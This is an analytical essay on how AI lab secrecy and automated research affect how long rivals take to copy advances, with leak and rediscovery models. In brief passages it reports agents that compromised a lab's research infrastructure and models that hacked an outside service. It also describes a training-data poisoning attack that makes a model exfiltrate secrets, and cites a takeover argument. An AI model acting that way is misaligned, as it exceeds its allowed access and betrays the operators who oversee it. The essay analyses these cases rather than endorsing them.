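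On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update that moved its AI forecasts earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

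In late 2026, agents can do many research tasks, but people still choose the tasks and interpret the results. Most arguments that automation will lengthen the copying lag assume that AI will do far more than this.

### Fewer people would know

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers the extreme case: an intelligence explosion, a short period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI systems surpass people in every important field. Its author thinks a company could plausibly keep an intelligence explosion secret, though this is somewhat unlikely, and warns readers not to expect much rigour.

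The author argues that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, in reply to the common objection that hundreds of employees would have to know. The company could move the engineers replaced by AI to other projects, so that outsiders wouldn't see a suspicious wave of departures.

Sharing a method with fewer people could make a leak much less likely. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, a group of 500 has a 99% chance of at least one leak that year, while a group of 20 has an 18% chance. The real risk per person is unknown, and it would probably be higher in the smaller group because rivals would try much harder to hire its members.

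Each of those twenty people would also know more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, recommends dividing up knowledge so that few people understand a complete method, but scientists who directed all the research would each understand most of it. One of them could give a competitor much more than a single engineer from a team of 500 could.

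The essay's author suggests keeping employees in separate groups and giving them AI assistants with access to more information than they have, so that the separation does not slow them down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal restricted information to someone not supposed to have it.

No lab could reduce its staff this far yet. At OpenAI, people still intervened in most of the longer tasks that agents completed, and someone who corrects an agent's work on a method is likely to learn something about the method.

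### AI workers cannot take a job elsewhere

A human researcher who knows a secret can resign and join a competitor, but an AI system can't. The essay illustrates how much control a company might have over its AI by imagining a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. The researcher cannot leave the site for years and has to take frequent lie-detector tests. Security staff monitor every conversation and read every note. Even the news the researcher receives about other parts of the project may be false.

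A company could store everything that went into and came out of an AI worker, question it at length and erase its memory afterwards, and much of this would be cheap. It could hardly treat human employees this way, and they would get less done if it tried. But it could use AI to monitor what they did on their computers, and keep anyone who seemed likely to leak information away from sensitive projects.

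All this assumes that the company controls its AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It had to shut down a service it used for training, and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Unreleased models also hacked Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that either incident gave a training method to a competitor, but an agent that can break into computers can also move information between them.

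Outsiders might cause such a leak deliberately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which someone plants material in a model's training data so that the model later collects secrets and passes them on. The essay's author also acknowledges that a lab can store a system's internal activity without understanding it. So although a rival can't hire away an AI worker, the AI could leak secrets in ways that a human employee couldn't.

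### Many small changes instead of one new product

o1 was easy to notice because anyone could watch it take time to think. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an advance that outsiders can spot and work backwards from. At the other extreme, they mention a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Automated research seems likely to produce many advances of the second kind, because agents can test thousands of minor changes that no researcher would have had time to try.

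Many small changes can add up to a large gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. A lab could get a threefold gain from one major discovery, or from about 37 changes that each improved efficiency by 3%, since 1.03³⁷ is about 3.

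If the lab used 37 small changes, leaks would help rivals much less. A former employee who remembered two of them would give a competitor a gain of about 6%, and the competitor might not know that the other 35 existed. Some changes might also work only with the lab's own software and chips. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, for example, was fitted to Google's machines.

Even the total gain can be hard to see. A more efficient method should let a lab lower its prices, but prices can fall for other reasons. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review by the testing company Artificial Analysis, found that an average task cost $1.99 with Google's new model, Argon, and $3.26 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Google was offering a temporary 50% discount. At full price, the task would cost $3.98 with Argon, more than with Astra.

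But a rival does not need the same 37 changes. If small improvements are common enough for one lab's agents to find dozens of them, another lab's agents can probably find a different set worth about as much. The first lab could therefore lose its lead even though secrecy would protect its individual changes very well.

### Why a lab might keep its best model

Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use, so keeping o1 inside the lab would have stopped the Shanghai group that trained on its outputs, though not most of the other early copies. Secrecy would hinder small companies and universities, which depend on such outputs, more than a large lab with its own research programme.

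Labs have usually released their best models to sell them. In January 2025 Gwern argued that this could change, because much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Such a model may try many approaches that fail before it solves a hard problem. The lab can remove the failed attempts and train a new model on the solution that remains. The new model then reaches similar answers more directly and can spend its own long searches on harder problems.

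Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. Few customers would pay for the roughly 100 attempts needed to get an answer. The lab pays for them once, and its next model might solve similar problems once in five attempts. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had sold o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, instead of using the chips to train its successor. If each new model made the same work much cheaper, a lab might skip selling the costly intermediate models and sell only a later one. Outsiders would never see the models in between, just as Go players never saw most of the versions AlphaZero went through during training.

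Another participant in the discussion asked where the feedback would come from on tasks that no program can check, such as summarising a book. Gwern also conceded that this kind of training might raise scores once and then add little. OpenAI later released o3, so the commercial reasons for selling a model evidently still outweighed the reasons for keeping it in-house then. Anthropic's Model 2, which generates data inside the company and is not for sale, is closer to what Gwern had in mind.

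*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more general argument. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company than to its customers. The company with the best model would speed up its research the most and get further ahead, which Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic. They think it could lead companies to cut back on releases, and to use some of their best systems only internally for as long as those systems remain in service.

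The essay on secret intelligence explosions adds several other motives. A company might fear that a foreign state would steal the model, that competitors would race harder if they knew about it, or that its own government would step in. The last two are reasons to hide the model's existence, not just to refuse to sell it.

A company that still needed income would probably sell a smaller model trained on the internal model's outputs. Rivals could study and distil that smaller model. They would get only part of the internal model's ability, but DeepSeek's small models showed that distillation can transfer a lot of ability from one model to another.

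### Rivals would have research AI too

Automation also helps labs that are trying to catch up. On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Argon and Astra the same score, 53, on its index of general ability. Google's previous model of that class had scored 30. If OpenAI's model could find a better training method that autumn, Google probably had a model that could find it too.

The two models might even look in the same places, because they have learned from much the same public text, including research papers, and would be working on similar programs with the same goal. Shared testing tools similarly lead people in software security to look in the same places. A human researcher may not think of an idea for years, as Gwern pointed out, but a lab with thousands of agents can try many ideas that look unpromising.

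Rediscovery would be slower if the leading lab's internal model were a generation ahead. The lab's agents might then find methods that its rivals' agents could not, and use them to build an even better model. Artificial Analysis can test only the models that companies let it, so Google and OpenAI's equal scores in September do not prove that the models they used for internal research were equally good. A commenter on the essay doubted that such a lead would be worth so much, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones.

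A follower with equally good AI would still need enough chips to test its ideas. Agents can easily propose changes, but finding out whether they work requires training models. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Automation could therefore shorten the lag for a company like Google and lengthen it for one like DeepSeek, even if both had equally capable agents.

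### How little it takes to give a method away

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, form one very large file that a company can lock away. The methods used to build the model are in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

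They also found little connection between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's attention mechanism changed the field, yet an engineer could explain it over the phone. In a workshop and follow-up interviews, 20 experts worried most about employees who let information slip at conferences and parties, and former employees who take what they know to their next job. The experts thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit some of these weaknesses. These are judgements about what is feasible, not counts of actual leaks.

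Researchers do talk to people at other companies. Shlegeris, who works outside the AI companies, says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. Staff have occasionally told him things that seemed to be important secrets. Such remarks would be more useful to a competitor's research director, who would have the chips and staff to test them.

The report describes five kinds of attacker and the protection that a company would need against each.

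| Attacker | Rough resources | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security |
| Professional hacker | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good industry practice |
| Criminal group, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Formal secrecy rules, separate networks, checks on staff |
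| Leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated buildings, intensive vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Stricter versions of all these, probably with government help |

The last two levels of protection would make it much harder for researchers to work together, which might slow a lab's research and lose it part of its lead. Automation could reduce that slowdown, because AI agents do not travel, work from home or give talks, and a company can isolate the computers they run on more easily than it can isolate several hundred people.

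Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without enough chips, data and engineers. For a thief who has them, it can be more useful than a stolen model, because it improves every model they train afterwards.

A determined state may still steal a secret that is kept from the public. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from most of the US Congress, but Soviet spies learned of it. Foreign governments are more likely than American competitors to spy on an AI company, so a foreign company might get a secret first, even if it is the least able to copy it legally.

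If an employee posted a public warning that AI was massively speeding up research, the essay's author expects that people would dismiss it as more hype. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI at work or a large amount of internal correspondence. A competitor might take a bare warning more seriously, but would learn from it only that the company had found something. Detailed proof that convinced the public could also reveal the method to rivals.

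### Chips, customers and investors

A lab needs enormous data centres, which are visible in satellite pictures, so a large research effort would be hard to hide. But according to the essay, a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are serving customers or running research agents. An outsider would have to estimate how much computing power the lab's customers were using and notice that a great deal was left over.

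A lab can also switch its chips from one use to another quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Its researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Someone watching the data centres from outside would probably have noticed nothing. Rivals can tell from a lab's large sites how much it can spend on research, but not what it has found.

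The need to raise money may be a more serious obstacle to secrecy. The essay's author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though the range of possible figures is far wider. Private investors have paid for projects of about that size. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and a gas project in Australia cost $54 billion. But those investors knew what they were paying for, and an AI company would have to show its secret results to at least some potential investors.

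The company could avoid some of this by continuing to sell weaker models. The essay also suggests it could give limited access to its best model to a few customers in a business where good analysis is very valuable, such as financial trading, or enter that business itself. Each of these would let the company earn money without a public launch. But it would lose customers if competitors sold better models, so it could comfortably hold back its best model only if its second-best could still compete.

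### What inside access is worth

Shlegeris estimates that inside access is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, which gives some idea of how much secrecy achieves today. The people he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. He thinks an ordinary technical employee has more than half of the chief executive's advantage over a well-connected outsider, so even the best-informed person at a lab would not be very far ahead.

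The estimate is a poor measure of the copying lag because it concerns information that helps make AI safer, and Shlegeris thinks secrets about training methods have mattered least for that purpose. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of access to the newest models, which is the main advantage a lab gets from automated research. Shlegeris doubts that the companies have many important technical secrets, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. But he adds that the developers of these downloadable models probably trained them on other models' outputs, so the developers may be further behind in methods than their models' scores suggest.

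He expects the gap to grow if one company pulls ahead because its AI is speeding up its research. A company that was sure of its lead could hold back a good model without losing customers, and use it for research. Outsiders would then learn less and less about the company's internal models from the ones it sold. They might also hear less gossip. Companies may also sell more finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model.

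The lab would also make more progress during each month of delay. *Model access for third parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and that the resulting difference in research speed could grow from twofold to sixtyfold. That forecast assumes that AI will speed up research at an ever-faster rate, which neither OpenAI's nor Google's figures yet show.

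Shlegeris says that regulation and pressure from employees could make companies more open. Competition may be a stronger force for now. According to the scores Artificial Analysis published in September, Google had just caught up with OpenAI, so neither company could have been confident enough of its lead to stop releasing models. Those scores don't show whether one of them, or Anthropic, has since pulled ahead with a model it has kept secret.

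## How much slower copying would be: a worked estimate

Nobody has measured how much longer an AI advance takes to copy when its inventor keeps it secret. We can still work out how much the o1 case shows, then use a simple model to see which assumptions matter most.

### What o1's ten months can show

No lab showed a copy of o1 in the 295 days, or 9.7 months, between the first Q* reports and o1-preview. Suppose a copy was equally likely to appear in any month of that period, and call the average number of copies per month λ. The chance of seeing none is then

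e^(−9.7λ)

which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/9.7, or 0.31 a month. That rate means an average wait of 3.2 months. The silence is therefore evidence against an average wait shorter than 3.2 months, but it sets no upper limit. It is compatible with an average of four months and with an average of forty years.

DeepSeek's preview came 2.3 months after the release, and R1, which matched the full o1, came 4.3 months after it. If a match took 4.3 months on average whether or not OpenAI released anything, 9.7 months would still pass without one about 10% of the time.

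The average wait after the release is no easier to estimate, because it also rests on a single observation. By the usual 95% standard, one wait of 2.3 months is compatible with an average anywhere between 19 days and seven years. Several companies released reasoning models that winter, but they were reacting to the same events with similar base models, so they count for much less than several independent cases. If the release made no difference and the average wait was ten months throughout, there would be a 38% chance of going as long without a copy as happened before the release, and a 20% chance of a copy within 69 days after it. Both would happen together about 8% of the time, so the timing is only weak evidence that the release mattered.

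Hidden projects weaken the evidence further. If a copy takes four months to build, nobody could have shown one in the first four months, so only the remaining 5.7 months without a copy count as evidence. The shortest average wait consistent with the data then drops from 3.2 months to 1.9. If labs would also have kept half of all copies to themselves, it drops to about one month.

Adding a second case makes secrecy look more effective than it is, because the secrets that become famous tend to be the ones that lasted. Google used AlphaEvolve for at least a year before announcing it, and no equivalent appeared in that time. Together the two cases total 21.7 months without a visible copy, which raises the shortest plausible average time to a copy to 7.2 months.

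### A model of rediscovery and leaks

An internal-only advance stops being exclusive when a rival rediscovers it or when it leaks. Suppose there are k rivals, each with a chance p of finding the method in any month, and a chance q that it leaks that month. The secret survives the month only if every rival misses it and nothing leaks, so the average wait in months is

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^k (1 − q))

With four rivals, p = 3% and q = 5%, the secret has an 84.1% chance of surviving each month and lasts 6.3 months on average. About half of such secrets would end within four months, but one in eight would last more than a year.

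The last column adds four months because a rival that learns of a method still needs time to build a system that uses it. Others took about four months to match the full o1 after its launch, and about as long to match AlphaEvolve after Google published the method.

| Case | Rivals | p | q | Average wait | With building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 3% | 5% | 6.3 months | 10.3 months |
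| Fewer leaks | 4 | 3% | 1% | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Fewer leaks, and rivals' AI doubles p | 4 | 6% | 1% | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| No leaks at all | 4 | 3% | 0% | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Only two serious rivals | 2 | 3% | 5% | 9.4 | 13.4 |

All these inputs are illustrative. A leak rate of 5% a month means an average of 20 months before a leak, a little slower than Mansfield found for American manufacturers. There is no good source for p. If all outsiders together found AI methods only as often as outsiders found the software flaws in RAND's stockpile (about 1.2% a month), the average wait with q at 1% would be nearly four years.

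In the first three cases, secrecy lengthens the lag from about four months to between eight and twelve, making copying two to three times slower. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the four months after o1's launch included time spent looking for the method, which a rival that has rediscovered it would already have done. If building takes two months instead of four, the lag under secrecy is six to ten months. The proportional effect is also smaller for advances that are expensive to build. Rivals needed nine to twelve months to match GPT-4 after its release, so adding the same four to eight months of delay would less than double that lag.

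Security matters less than one might expect. Even a lab that never leaked anything would keep its secret for only 8.7 months on average, because rivals would still find the method themselves. If better research AI raised each rival's monthly chance of finding it from 3% to 4%, that would cancel the benefit of cutting the monthly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%.

Secrecy might lower p as well as q, in which case copying would take longer than these estimates. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a model in which people advance a field either by refining the best existing solution or by making a larger but rarer leap. People who can't see the best solution can refine only their own, which is usually weaker, so they depend more on leaps. The paper's example of a closed setting is a race to build frontier AI.

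### When discoveries are not independent

The formula treats the four rivals' chances of success as independent, but the same mistake, such as testing a method only on small models, can hold all of them back. If they always succeed or fail together, they count as one rival, and the average wait in the base case doubles from 6.3 to 12.7 months.

Some ideas are also much easier to find than others. Suppose each rival has a 5.5% monthly chance of finding an obvious method and a 0.5% chance of finding an obscure one, and that half of a lab's secrets are of each kind. The average chance is still 3%, but the average wait at a leak rate of 5% rises from 6.3 months to 9.3. Cutting the leak rate to 1% then lengthens the average wait only from 4.1 months to 4.8 for obvious methods, but from 14.5 months to 33.7 for obscure ones. A lab therefore gains most from protecting ideas that nobody else is close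 to finding, although it may not know which those are.

Methods that are useful only in combination take longer to copy. In the base case, a particular rival needs 12.7 months on average to get one method, if the other labs keep their own discoveries secret and a leak reaches everyone. If the rival needs three methods before any is useful, and learns of each separately, it takes about 23 months. If it needs ten, it takes about three years. If each method helps on its own, the rival has about 65% of them after 12.7 months, and probably a similar share of the benefit. A single leak that revealed the whole combination would remove most of the extra delay, as would a different combination that worked equally well.

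### How many advances a lab holds alone

The average number of advances that only one lab has equals the rate at which it makes them, multiplied by the average time it keeps each one:

advances held = advances per month × copying lag in months

A lab that makes one advance a month and keeps each to itself for 10.3 months before rivals copy it will have about ten uncopied advances at any time. If its research doubles in speed and the lag stays the same, it will have about 21. If each advance makes training 3% more efficient, ten give the lab an advantage of about 34%, and 21 give it about 86%.

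Faster copying may not be enough to offset this. If rivals' better AI also cuts the lag to 8.4 months, the lab still has about 17 advances to itself. To keep the number at ten, rivals would have to halve the lag to just over five months. If building takes four of those months, they would have to discover each advance in little more than a month.

But rivals have secrets too, and may also be speeding up. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses a similar model to argue that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progressed fairly gradually. In the model, each project can use every published innovation as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore works fastest and adds to its secrets fastest, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. Kokotajlo also expected research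 to speed up far more than leaks and spying, which would still depend on people and institutions much like today's.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument, in which he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A lab with ten secret advances is ten months ahead of a rival that makes one advance a month, but only five months ahead of a rival that makes two.

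Public research shortens the lead in time further. Kokotajlo compares it to a strong wind that pushes both cars. If 90% of the leading lab's new ideas come from public work, faster progress everywhere adds slightly to its lead in ideas but greatly reduces its lead in months. So when all labs speed up equally, the leader can have more secret methods without being further ahead in time. Its lead in time grows only if it speeds up more than its rivals or keeps its methods secret for longer.

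### Converting the lag into ordinary progress

A lag of ten months matters more when a lab gets more done in each month. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

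Multiplying the lag by the speed gives the progress that the leading lab makes before others catch up with a particular advance, in months at the earlier rate:

| Copying lag | Earlier speed | 1.3 times | Twice | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (released) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 8.4 months (secret, few leaks, better rival AI) | 8 | 11 | 17 | 25 |
| 10.3 months (secret, base case) | 10 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
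| 12.1 months (secret, few leaks) | 12 | 16 | 24 | 36 |

If a lab works twice as fast as before, it can build on an advance that rivals copy in four months as much as it once could with an eight-month lead. If the lab also keeps the advance secret, the equivalent lead is 21 months in the base case.

The table assumes that the lab's speed stays constant during the lag. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As a milder example, suppose a lab starts at twice the earlier speed and then doubles its speed every six months. During a lag of 10.3 months, it would make about 40 months of ordinary progress, compared with 21 months at constant speed.

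Rivals also make progress during the lag, so none of these figures is the leader's lead over them. In the base case, if the leader works at twice the earlier speed and a rival works at the earlier speed, the leader does 10.3 months more work than the rival. If both work at twice the earlier speed, the leader's only advantage is the advance it started with. METR's estimate is for Anthropic alone, and Google reported no significant speed-up in October.

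### Published models of how advances spread

The closest published model comes from an economist, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, who studies whether two rival countries could agree to pause AI development. The country that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In a simple version, its progress each month is

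a + δG

where a is its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, which makes diffusion responsible for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

If each of the leader's methods had a 10.6% chance of reaching the follower in any month, a method would take 9.4 months on average to reach it. That is close to the base case's 10.3 months, but the agreement means little because neither figure comes from data on actual copying. Gan chose values that would put the follower six months behind and let it catch up in 12 months if the leader stopped. These targets rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which also points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. The result is sensitive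 to the targets. In the simple version, diffusion would account for 94% of the follower's progress if it were four months behind and 58% if it were eight months behind.

Halving diffusion in Gan's full model adds only 2.9 months to the 12 that the follower needs to catch up. But this is the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader continues at a steady speed v, the gap in the simple version settles at

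(v − a) / δ

If secrecy halved diffusion (δ), this gap would double. A follower that was six months behind would end up twelve months behind, although the gap would take about a year to grow halfway to its new size. Doubling the lag is at the lower end of the two- to threefold slowdown in the rediscovery model. If v and a both double, the gap doubles but the lag in months stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's cars.

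*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how secrecy affects companies' decisions, without including copying. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and each sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to keep to a slower pace. A secret advance could therefore increase a lab's lead even if its rival would easily match the advance after learning of it.

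*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little computing power catch up with the frontier. It assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, but acknowledges that keeping methods secret could slow smaller developers substantially. They still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remains shared, but the paper does not estimate the delay.

The value of a secret method also depends on how much of a model's ability comes from methods rather than from computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Computing power explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods that spread across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient,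 while the computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

Secret methods mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. But these are averages over the whole period, so an advance that a company had to itself for a few months would not show up in them. The data also stop soon after the first reasoning models came out.

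If a lab could keep secret all the improvements in method that Mertens and colleagues found spreading across the field, a 10.3-month lag would make its training nearly three times as efficient as its rivals'. A rival with three times as much computing power could make up the difference without discovering any of the lab's methods.
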